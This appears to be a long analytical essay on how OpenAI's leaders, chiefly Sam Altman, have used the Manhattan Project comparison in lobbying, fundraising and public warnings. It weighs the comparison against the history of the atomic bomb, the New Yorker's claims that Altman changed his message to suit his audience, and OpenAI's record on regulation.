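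On 13 March 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ideas for a national AI plan. The company set out what it wanted from the government and warned that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It cited DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model had startled American companies in January, and described it as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state. DeepSeek's known backer was a Chinese hedge fund. As in 2017, OpenAI made a Chinese company's work sound more like a government programme than the public evidence showed.

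The letter is good evidence for the national-standing reading because OpenAI followed this warning with requests that would all have helped the company, though some may also be good policy. It asked the federal government to shield AI developers from the many laws that states were considering, in return for a voluntary partnership. It wanted the right to train models on copyrighted material, and argued that Chinese developers would use such material anyway. It also asked for export controls that would favour American technology, help with building infrastructure, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies.

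Many companies were making the same argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes big technology firms promoting a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Altman had used this argument since at least 2017, when few people in Washington had heard of AGI.

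In an October letter to the same White House office, OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and their suppliers. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the loans that pay for AI chips. After an outcry she withdrew the word, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

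Companies in many industries lobby for tax credits, so wanting one doesn't show that OpenAI saw itself as a new Manhattan Project. The size of the favours it considered reasonable to discuss stands out more. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but the department was buying a service, and the sum was far below the billions Altman had wanted for research in 2017.

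### The officials' Manhattan Project

By 2025 American officials were making the comparison more loudly than OpenAI was. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticised the recommendation for its "threadbare evidence". "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his co-authors, argued that an American bid for exclusive control could provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack (reported in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, 2025).

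On 28 February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge with Brockman and said there that the United States was at the start of a second Manhattan Project and had to win it. That day about a thousand scientists at nine national laboratories were trying out AI models from OpenAI and other companies. A month earlier OpenAI had agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons.

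These were Wright's words, not Brockman's, even though Brockman was present. Wright also had his own reasons for the comparison, since his department descends from the Manhattan Project, owns Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and has to persuade Congress to fund them every year. An energy secretary would probably have made this comparison even if OpenAI had never existed.

Trump made the comparison official on 24 November 2025, when he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform that researchers could use to train models and test ideas. In December the department named OpenAI as one of 24 organisations that had signed agreements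 to take part.

The Genesis Mission is a government programme, and OpenAI is one of many partners, including its direct competitors. The Department of Energy owns the laboratories and runs the platform. Trump's order is about scientific discovery, not a race to AGI. The Wire China criticised the administration's talk of a contest with China, but wrote that the administration seemed sceptical of AGI and more interested in protecting the dominance of American technology. Altman usually used the Manhattan Project comparison to mean the invention of AGI, while Trump and Wright meant American strength in AI generally. OpenAI could benefit from their meaning without endorsing it.

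The officials' speeches show that the comparison had become useful in Washington, but they can't show what Altman meant by it in 2015 or 2019. He may have helped to make it popular, though officials are at least as likely to have arrived at it themselves, because it is the obvious American example of a government and its scientists winning a race.

### Whether AI is the state's business

An AI company can still be right to go to the government. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, officials would need to know, and a company that kept quiet would deserve more blame than one that exaggerated. Governments also have to decide what to do about foreign weapons programmes before they have proof. If Altman had really believed in 2017 that China was secretly building AGI, it would have been strange for him not to tell an intelligence agency.

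Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is the natural comparison, and it helps Altman in one respect, because having an interest in a warning doesn't make it false or dishonest. Szilard stood to gain from the alarm about a German bomb, since the first government money, a modest $6,000, went towards materials for experiments that he and Fermi were planning. The refugee physicists still raised the alarm in good faith, although Allied investigators discovered in late 1944 that the German programme was far weaker than the physicists had feared.

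But Einstein's letter to Roosevelt made two claims that an intelligence officer could have checked. Einstein wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research. Altman, by contrast, offered the officials "I've heard things" as evidence when he asked for billions.

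When the government asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run the reactors at Hanford, it covered DuPont's costs and protected it against losses. DuPont had been accused of profiteering in the First World War and wanted to avoid the same charge, so it took a fee of one dollar and gave up any claim to the patents. The United States owned the plants. In its 2025 letters, OpenAI asked for help with its costs and protection from state laws, but it did not offer the government ownership of anything it built.

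## Does OpenAI resemble the Manhattan Project?

DuPont built the Hanford reactors for a fee of one dollar and left them to the government, while OpenAI builds for itself. How much that difference matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. As a warning, the comparison holds only if AI is dangerous in something like the way the bomb was. As a claim to national standing, it holds only if OpenAI is doing something like the job that Groves's organisation did for the state. A founder myth requires neither, because a story about one man's destiny can work without an accurate account of the wartime project.

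Altman's words at the 2019 dinner were about scale, which is also the easiest thing to check.

### Staff, money and share of output

| | Manhattan Project | OpenAI in July 2019 | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 125,310 at the peak, in June 1944 | About 100 | About 4,500 in March, with a plan for 8,000 by the end of the year |
| Money | $2.2 billion, 1942–1946 | $1 billion from Microsoft, perhaps over a decade or more | Plan for about $600 billion of compute by 2030 |
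| Yearly share of US output | 0.4 per cent in the peak year | About 0.0005 per cent | Plan for about 0.4 per cent |

The wartime staff figure comes from a once-secret personnel report. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, points out that the figure understates how many people worked on the project, because turnover was high. Construction crews at Hanford lost about a fifth of their workers every month. By the end of 1946 the project's contractors had hired about 610,000 people. Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million of them, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before it was used.

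The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of about $148 million. In its peak year the project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of the country's output. A note in the study gives 1946 as the peak year, which must be a mistake. Monthly figures from the official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, show $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. The 1944 figure was about 0.4 per cent of that year's output, so that percentage is still correct.

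OpenAI was tiny by comparison in July 2019. The recent result it was proudest of was a system that could beat the world's best Dota 2 players. According to The Irish Times, Nadella said Microsoft might pay out its $1 billion in stages over a decade or more. Spread over ten years, that is $100 million a year. As a share of the economy, the Manhattan Project's peak spending was more than 800 times larger, and the project employed about 1,250 times as many people as OpenAI.

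If Altman meant OpenAI's resources at the time, he was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. But he told Metz that he meant "the level of ambition we aspire to", and comparing staff numbers can't disprove that. He could have meant that AGI would change the world as much as the bomb did, which is still an open question, or that OpenAI would one day need resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

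CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is $120 billion a year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that the Manhattan Project's peak share of US output, 0.4 per cent, would now be about $122 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would roughly match the project's peak spending, as a share of output, for five years. Its total spending would be about 2 per cent of one year's US output, compared with a little under 1 per cent for the whole Manhattan Project.

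These are only plans, and they change. In November 2025 Altman had written of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. The economy will also grow, which might bring the yearly share down to about a third of 1 per cent. And OpenAI will use much of the compute to answer its customers' questions, an expense Groves did not have. Still, Altman's boast was absurd as a description of 2019 but has turned out to be a fairly good forecast of what OpenAI would try to raise, helped by the fact that he was the one asking for the money.

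OpenAI's headcount hasn't caught up with the Manhattan Project's in the same way. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had about 4,500 employees, roughly one for every 28 on the wartime payroll at its peak. The ratio understates OpenAI's size because most of the wartime workers built and ran plants. On Wellerstein's graph, the couple of thousand people at Los Alamos barely show up beside Oak Ridge and Hanford. OpenAI is closer to Los Alamos than to the whole project, because it employs researchers, programmers and sales staff while other companies make its chips and build its data centres.

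Growth in AI spending has also made one of the best early criticisms of the comparison out of date. The 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina, counted money among the differences. It suggested that world investment in AI might reach the Manhattan Project's level over several decades, but this took about six years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, several times the Manhattan Project's peak share. That figure covers the whole industry, not just OpenAI.

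### A state project and a private company

Berg and Ho suggested that people who talk of a "Manhattan Project for AI" seem to have three features in mind: the US government starts the project, it pools the computing power of private companies, and it spends a share of national output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings. OpenAI's plans have only the third feature.

Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI development does not pool its people and resources in one effort. In 1942 the United States had an unusual concentration of physicists, many of them refugees from Europe, and the war let the government put most of the relevant ones to work on a single goal. Martin and Halina wrote of today's AI experts that "by no means are they all bending to the same oars." Researchers who fall out with OpenAI can join a competitor or start one, as the founders of Anthropic did. Computing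 power is also spread across many organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American computing resources under one organisation would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much computing power.

Richard Rhodes, who wrote the standard history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, takes a mixed view. In a 2023 interview, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether it made sense to call for a Manhattan Project for some new technology. Rhodes thought not, because the basic science was already known when the project began and the work was mostly a vast feat of engineering. He also said that it was a secret government project, that people could go to jail for giving away the secret, and that nobody was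 launching a start-up with an investment firm's money to build the bomb.

But Rhodes also told Patel that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He wanted laws to govern it, as countries had tried, with some success, to do with nuclear weapons. So he accepted the comparison of the stakes but not of how the work was organised. This view is more useful for warning about AI than for arguing that a company should have a state programme's privileges. Rhodes is an authority on how the bomb was built, but his opinion about the future of AI is no better than any other well-informed person's.

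The interview also shows that Altman's comparison was ordinary in his field. Patel told Rhodes, who hadn't known, that his book was a cult classic among AI researchers. They had recommended it to Patel because the early chapters, in which a few physicists see what is coming before anyone else, reminded them of their own field. Patel himself compared Sutskever to Szilard. Altman may have been a little more willing than his colleagues to make the comparison to a reporter, but he probably didn't have to invent it.

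Another difference is that OpenAI has to sell its products. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with decades of federal energy research. It found that the two projects might offer some useful analogies for energy policy, but that the differences could limit their value as models. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to succeed in a market. New energy technology does, and it has to serve several goals that sometimes conflict. OpenAI is much more like the energy programme in this respect, because it wants paying subscribers as well as AGI.

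OpenAI's need for customers also limits its secrecy. It withholds a great deal about how it makes its leading models, but it has to make its products public to sell them. The War Department kept the bomb secret even from the vice-president, Harry Truman. As a senator investigating waste, Truman had been ready to inspect the project's plants, but by Rhodes's account he stayed away because Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to. He learned what the plants were for only after he became president. Wartime secrecy was still less complete than its reputation suggests, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the dimensions of the plutonium bomb.

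### Knowing when the work is done

Martin and Halina also pointed out that the Manhattan Project had a clear technical problem to solve. The physicists knew that enough of the right material, packed closely enough, would explode. They had to work out how to make the material and how to pack it. After the Trinity test, everyone involved knew they had succeeded.

AGI has no clear equivalent of the Trinity test, because people don't agree on what AGI is. Martin and Halina added that researchers did not understand the principles behind intelligence, so a crash programme would be a much riskier investment than the bomb had been. This second argument has held up less well. Patel explained to Rhodes that AI researchers had found "scaling laws", regular patterns that let them estimate in advance how much better a larger model will predict text and reason. A company that can make such estimates can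 have good reason to spend billions without a theory of intelligence, but it can't use them to predict which model will count as AGI.

Officials regarded the Manhattan Project's mission as complete when Japan surrendered, and more than 10,000 workers left around the end of the war. OpenAI also has no comparable end point, because each model leads to the next and customers expect new ones.

This weakens the claim to national standing. Governments give wartime projects exceptional powers partly because they expect to take those powers back. If a company asks for similar help in reaching a goal nobody can recognise, the exception may never end.

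### Harm and the decision to use it

The bomb was meant to destroy, and everyone who knew the project's purpose knew that a great many people would die if Groves and Oppenheimer succeeded. OpenAI sells systems that write, answer questions and produce computer code. The harm they do usually comes from errors, malicious users or side effects such as lost jobs.

The comparison can still support a warning, since people can be killed by things that were never meant to kill them, but that warning is closer to one about reactors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, noted that Altman had suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that oversees American nuclear power plants. The article drew some lessons from the nuclear analogy but stressed the differences. Altman's proposal fits the history of peaceful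 nuclear power better than the weapons history he mentioned at dinner. His comparisons of AI to the printing press, before the Senate, and to the transistor, in his conversation with Von, were even further from the bomb.

Martin and Halina found one strong likeness, in what happens after the work succeeds. In June 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb in war and correctly predicted an arms race. The government used the bomb anyway. Martin and Halina expected AI researchers to have just as little say over what governments and companies did with their work.

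Most of OpenAI's employees have little control over how its technology is used, but its leaders have much more. Oppenheimer could not take back the bombs after he handed them over. OpenAI's main models run on computers that it controls or rents, so the company decides who can use them and for what, and can cut customers off. Altman's role combines parts of Oppenheimer's and Groves's with a little of Truman's. He therefore has more responsibility for how people use the technology than Oppenheimer had for how the bombs were used.

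In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Erik Torenberg (2026) imagined a truly private Manhattan Project. In the summer of 1945, a company run by Oppenheimer calls Truman to offer him two atomic bombs for sale. Truman wants to use them on Japan. The company replies that it will supply a bomb only with a switch that disarms it over cities, and that it will keep its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg was writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of Anthropic's models, and he wanted the government to win.

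The essay is a polemic that uses a fictional company, but its point applies to anyone who says a private laboratory deserves the standing of the Manhattan Project. If officials really believed that a company was building something like the bomb, they would be unlikely to fund it and leave it in charge. They would want to own the technology, or at least control it. OpenAI's founders seem to have understood this when they imagined the government taking over their laboratory, which is a reason to doubt that they always saw the comparison as a way to get favours.

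### The German bomb and Joseph Rotblat

The scientists who started the American project did so because they feared a German one, but that fear was largely unfounded. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and a military delegation in June 1942 that he was sceptical, and the Germans abandoned the idea. The US Army formally established the Manhattan Project two months later.

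According to PBS, the German army had already decided to keep its uranium research at laboratory scale because a bomb would take an enormous industrial effort and would not be ready soon. Germany put that kind of effort into rockets instead. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) credited the German physicists with quietly playing down the bomb to keep it from Hitler, but PBS disputes this. Either way, the Americans were racing against a programme that was no longer trying to build a bomb.

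Groves later explained that until he had proof to the contrary, he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry. "Any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous," he said, as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. That was reasonable in 1942, when underestimating Germany might have allowed Hitler to get nuclear weapons.

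According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they did say. That year the physicist Niels Bohr escaped from Denmark with a rough sketch that Heisenberg had given him. Rhodes told Patel that the theorist Hans Bethe looked at it at Los Alamos and asked whether the Germans meant to drop a reactor on them. In 1944 the Alsos Mission, an intelligence unit that Groves sent to Europe, helped settle whether Germany would get a bomb.

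Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could stop Hitler from using a German one. In a passage printed in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he recalled that he had doubts from the beginning but stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up on a bomb long before, he resigned and went back to England. Rhodes told Patel that Rotblat left in May 1945, after Germany's defeat, but according to a note accompanying the extract from Rotblat's memoir in the museum's *Rotblat Account*, he left before Christmas.

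The museum describes Joseph Rotblat, who won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons, as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. Rotblat said the others stayed because the work becomes an addiction, "you just go on for the sake of producing a gadget", and the justification comes afterwards. Scientific American has applied his explanation to AI researchers.

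Part of this history is reassuring for someone who says that a rival will build AGI first. Altman's rival in 2015 was real, unlike the German bomb that the Americans had feared. Google owned DeepMind, which was openly trying to build AGI. Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese project is a closer parallel to the American fear of a German bomb. Groves's reasoning also shows that a careful person can be wrong about a rival without being foolish.

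Rotblat worked on the bomb because he feared Hitler would build one. Investigators could check whether that threat was real, and Rotblat noticed when it no longer was. Altman's argument began with Google, but by 2025, when he spoke to Von, it was about whoever might get there if OpenAI slowed down. No investigation could establish that there is nobody like that. The argument may still be correct, but no discovery could show the people who believe it when to stop.

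The bomb also protected its owners in a way that a second AI laboratory does not. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, could think of no shelter from an atomic bomb and concluded that the only defence was to have one too and threaten to use it. An Allied bomb that arrived second would still have deterred Hitler. But if the danger of AI is that somebody will lose control of a powerful system by accident, a second company with such a system deters nothing and adds another place where an accident could happen. OpenAI's leaders therefore need a justification that the history of the German bomb doesn't provide, which is that they would be more careful than the others and that this would make the whole field safer.

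Rhodes thinks somebody would have built an atomic bomb even without the war. Once fission became public, the physics was so plain that France, Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan all began thinking about a bomb. But he told Patel that it might not have happened so quickly without the war, because fear of Germany had made countries hurry. He described what followed as a chain in which each country armed itself against another: "We, because of Germany. The Soviets, because of us." OpenAI's leaders could be right that somebody will eventually build AGI and still be responsible for how soon it comes and for how many others try to build it because OpenAI did.

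## Did the comparison change with the audience?

Physicists hurried to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s because they feared a German one, and many of them later asked for controls because they were afraid of what they had built. Comparisons to the Manhattan Project can therefore support arguments for speed or for caution, and Altman's critics say he chose whichever argument suited his listeners.

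### The New Yorker's claim

In a New Yorker investigation, Farrow and Marantz accused Altman of changing how he used the comparison depending on his audience. The investigation appeared on 6 April 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Kanchwala's summary of the charge, in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026), says that Altman often compared the development of AGI to the Manhattan Project, but stressed urgency and national competition when he spoke to government officials. According to the same summary, he told people worried about safety about AGI's dangers and the need for careful, internationally coordinated development.

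The first half of the claim has better support, because Farrow and Marantz described specific meetings in 2017 at which Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". For the second half, they relied on people who knew Altman when he was founding OpenAI. In a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that the researchers most capable of building advanced AI were among the most frightened of it, so to recruit them Altman had to say he was as scared as they were. Farrow added that Altman told Musk the new laboratory would put safety first and be willing to slow down.

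Both men were describing Altman's general pitch, and neither said that Altman mentioned the Manhattan Project to the frightened researchers. Marantz said that a "constant thread of analogies to the Manhattan project" ran through the case for founding OpenAI, but his only example in the interview was the 2015 email to Musk.

Farrow and Marantz talked to more than a hundred people, and to Altman more than a dozen times. Their reporting makes it credible that Altman tends to tell different people different things. It is weaker evidence that he did so with this comparison, since most of those people were talking about his honesty in general.

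Several outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the New Yorker's reporting and did not confirm it independently. Some also made it harsher. In Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, the official who looked into the Chinese project concludes that Altman "had made it all up". The official is quoted as saying only that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", which could be true even if Altman believed the claim.

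### Nine remarks, 2015–2025

The table lists nine nuclear comparisons that OpenAI's leaders made from 2015 to 2025, with the audience for each. The list is not complete. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, for example, Altman compared oversight of AI with that of nuclear weapons, and in a Washington Post article that July he suggested something like an IAEA for AI.

| Date said | Date published | Speaker | Audience | Used to urge |
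|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | 2024 | Altman | Elon Musk, by private email | Speed, recruitment |
| Summer 2017 | 6 April 2026 | Altman | US intelligence officials, in private | Speed, funding |
| 2017 | 6 April 2026 | Brockman, as a colleague paraphrased him | OpenAI staff | Funding |
| Summer 2019 | 31 March 2023 | Altman | Cade Metz, over dinner | Nothing in particular |
| Spring 2023 | By September 2023 | Altman | Audiences on a tour of 22 countries | Caution |
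| 16 May 2023 | Same day | Altman | A Senate subcommittee | Caution |
| 22 May 2023 | Same day | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | The general public | Caution |
| 21–22 July 2023 | Same days | Altman | His Twitter followers | Nothing in particular |
| July 2025 | 23 July 2025 | Altman | Theo Von and his listeners | Nothing in particular |

The last column records what a persuaded listener would have done or supported, based on the reported words rather than a guess at the speaker's motives. "Speed" means building AGI sooner or before a rival, "caution" means accepting limits or outside control, "funding" means giving OpenAI money, and "recruitment" means getting people to work on the project. The table leaves out comparisons by senators, the energy secretary and OpenAI employees who did not lead the company.

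The 2015 email counts as an appeal to speed because Altman wanted someone to develop advanced AI before Google, and as recruitment because he wanted to hire the field's top 50 people. He surely hoped for Musk's money too, but he didn't ask for it in that email. In another, listed in The Tech Emails Files, he asked Musk for funding for each of the next three years, writing "Can you do $20MM a year".

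The podcast with Von is the hardest to code. Altman talked about scientists who ask "what have we done?", but he asked Von's listeners for nothing in that passage, so "nothing in particular" describes the remark about the bomb best. A reasonable person could disagree. Someone coding by mood would call the remark caution, and someone coding the whole interview might call it speed, because Altman also talked about a race. Coding the remark as caution would weaken any claim that he stopped expressing unease after 2023.

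Five of the nine remarks in the table urged speed or caution. Altman made the two urging speed in private, in 2015 and 2017, and he and his colleagues made the three urging caution in public, in the spring of 2023. If speed and caution were unrelated to privacy, the two private remarks would be the two urging speed only one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two remarks from five. The pattern is less suggestive than that, because the three cautious remarks belonged to a single campaign for regulation, and counting them as one raises the chance to one in three. Adding the remarks from 2024 would change these odds again.

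This also differs from the pattern the New Yorker reported, because officials did not always hear about urgency. Senators heard the call for caution. Officials in the Biden administration heard it too, according to Marantz, who said that Altman went to the White House "all the time" and told them their executive order on AI did not go far enough. The message may have depended as much on the year as on the audience.

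The table has no example of the other half of the New Yorker's claim, since none of the nine audiences was a group of safety researchers. In the published accounts of the three cautious remarks, Altman and his colleagues mentioned the IAEA, nuclear reactors or nuclear energy, but not the Manhattan Project. Musk was the listener most worried about safety, yet the email to him comparing the new laboratory to the Manhattan Project stressed beating Google.

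One of the private remarks became public through a lawsuit, and the other two through an investigation into whether Altman could be trusted. Lawyers and investigative reporters look for inconsistencies, so a private meeting at which Altman calmly recommended caution would be much less likely to be reported.

### Hedley's proposal and the "countries plan"

OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about what to learn from nuclear weapons. In 2017 Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. He suggested a coalition of AI laboratories in different countries and an international body for cooperation on safety.

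Brockman reportedly proposed the opposite. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* quotes the New Yorker's description of the plan, in which OpenAI could "enrich itself by playing world powers" against one another, including China and Russia, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Staff called this the "countries plan". Hedley summed up Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" This is the closest example in the table to a nuclear comparison by Brockman alone, but the wording is Hedley's.

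It isn't clear what Brockman meant by "worked." He may have meant that fear of falling behind had made governments pay enormous sums for bombs, or that nuclear-armed countries had deterred one another from using them. The first would explain how OpenAI could make money. The second could at least be a theory of how to keep the peace, though a poor one if the main danger is that somebody accidentally loses control of the technology.

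Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as "a prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two rival governments can each pay OpenAI a price *p*. If only one pays, it gains a lead worth *s* and its rival loses *s*.

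- If the rival pays, paying costs *p* and refusing costs *s*.
- If the rival refuses, paying brings *s* − *p* and refusing brings nothing.

Paying is better by *s* − *p* in both cases, so each government pays whenever the price is lower than the value of the lead. Both then lose *p*, and neither gets ahead.

The more dangerous or powerful the technology seems, the larger *s* becomes and the more OpenAI could charge. A frightening speech about AGI would therefore have helped the sale, even if the speaker was sincere. Clark made a similar point when he said the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

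Hedley told the New Yorker that nobody disputed his premise that this was "potentially the most destructive technology ever invented", and that the question had become "what if we sold it to Putin?" A junior researcher remembered thinking during a meeting that the idea was completely insane. The New Yorker reported, based on documents from the time, that the plan was popular with OpenAI's executives, who dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. Landymore wrote that they dropped it some months later. Hedley thought Altman had always given more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

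Brockman says he never seriously entertained an auction. OpenAI called the New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said that people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Marantz said in the WNYC Studios interview that one defence he and Farrow heard was that the company had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. These answers can be consistent, since sharing a technology with every major power is a kind of cooperation. But they contradict Clark, who remembered that the point of the plan was money.

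Both named critics have reasons to be biased against OpenAI. Clark is now head of policy at Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Hedley later joined other former employees in opposing OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Still, their accounts agree with each other and, according to the New Yorker, with documents. OpenAI's leaders probably discussed the plan more seriously than the company now admits, though nobody has shown that they ever offered anything to a foreign government.

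Hedley's rejected proposal closely resembles the governance post that Brockman signed six years later. Brockman may have changed his mind as the technology improved. The change was also convenient, because by 2023 OpenAI had billions from Microsoft and no longer needed a bidding war.

### Innocence and opportunism

Someone could sincerely urge speed on some people and caution on others. If AGI will be as powerful as Altman says, it matters a great deal who builds it first and how carefully they do it. It would make sense to stress the first point to intelligence officials, who watch foreign rivals, and the second to senators, who write laws.

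Leo Szilard did something similar. In 1939 he helped Einstein urge Roosevelt to support uranium research, and in July 1945 he organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. By then Germany, the reason for hurrying, had surrendered. Few people call Szilard an opportunist, because the facts had changed and he appealed to a president both times.

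Altman can argue that the facts changed as well as his audience. OpenAI had nothing in 2017 that would have alarmed a senator, and by May 2023 it had GPT-4. Farrow said that Altman attributes his shifts to changing circumstances, "not totally unfairly." Altman has also made both points to the same audience. In the governance post, he and his colleagues wrote that superintelligence needed strict control and that stopping it was impractical.

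But his emphasis has also followed political power. He had encouraged Biden's officials to regulate more, but on a phone call with Trump before the 2025 inauguration he appealed to Trump's "love of a big story and of a big deal", according to The Japan Times (2025), and told him the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration. Nobody has reported that he mentioned the bomb on that call, and any chief executive would try to interest a new president, but the call is still a good example of what his critics complain about, that he changes his message to suit his audience.

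The innocent explanation also doesn't cover what Altman reportedly told the intelligence officials. A speaker can stress rivalry over danger without misleading anyone, but whether China had launched a secret project is a question of fact, and the need for both speed and care doesn't excuse asserting it without proof. If he said it as reported, he was at best reckless in passing on a rumour.

A third possibility is that Altman was sincerely worried about China in one room and about safety in the next. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says that Altman blames his reputation on a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict, which he admits caused problems earlier in his career. Sue Yoon, a former board member, thinks he can convince himself of his own shifting sales pitches. If she is right, his evident sincerity before the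 Senate, which impressed Marcus, would be poor evidence of what he would say or do elsewhere.

Notes from the 2017 meetings would help decide between these explanations. If Altman also told the intelligence officials that AGI might be catastrophic and that OpenAI would slow down when safety required it, the charge of opportunism would be much weaker. If he talked only about China and money, the charge would be stronger, especially if he was also promising recruits during those months that the lab would be willing to slow down. The officials presumably kept some record, but none has become public.

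A message its audience didn't want to hear would be even better evidence. Altman's 2026 call in New Delhi for something like the IAEA comes close, since Washington opposed formal structures for global AI governance, but he made it at an international summit where many delegates would have welcomed it. Making the same request privately to Trump's officials would have counted for more, as would telling worried safety researchers that OpenAI had to hurry because of China.

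## Did OpenAI act on its warnings?

Nobody has published notes from Altman's 2017 meetings, but much of what OpenAI has done since May 2023 is public. That month its leaders called for national and international rules, research into controlling superintelligence, and coordination among the leading developers, perhaps by limiting how fast AI improved each year. OpenAI could act on each of these proposals itself, or at least support others who tried to.

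A company whose software has just attacked another business will probably slow down whatever its leaders believe. The best evidence of whether OpenAI meant its warnings would therefore be whether it made sacrifices when it was free not to.

### Rules for OpenAI

While Altman toured world capitals in 2023 calling for global regulation, the European Union was writing its AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain what OpenAI had sent EU officials about the law. In a September 2022 white paper, the company argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself "high risk", a label that would bring strict transparency and human oversight requirements. OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output could pass for a person's. It also asked for exemptions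 for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents don't establish how much difference OpenAI made. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but rejected proposals to make them the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goals.

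The white paper contradicts the warnings less than it seems. OpenAI sent it eight months before the governance post, and it was about systems far weaker than those for which the post proposed strict rules. Altman's conduct is harder to defend. In the same week as the governance post, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He took this back within days.

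The final version of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, partly resembles what Altman had asked the Senate for. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused.

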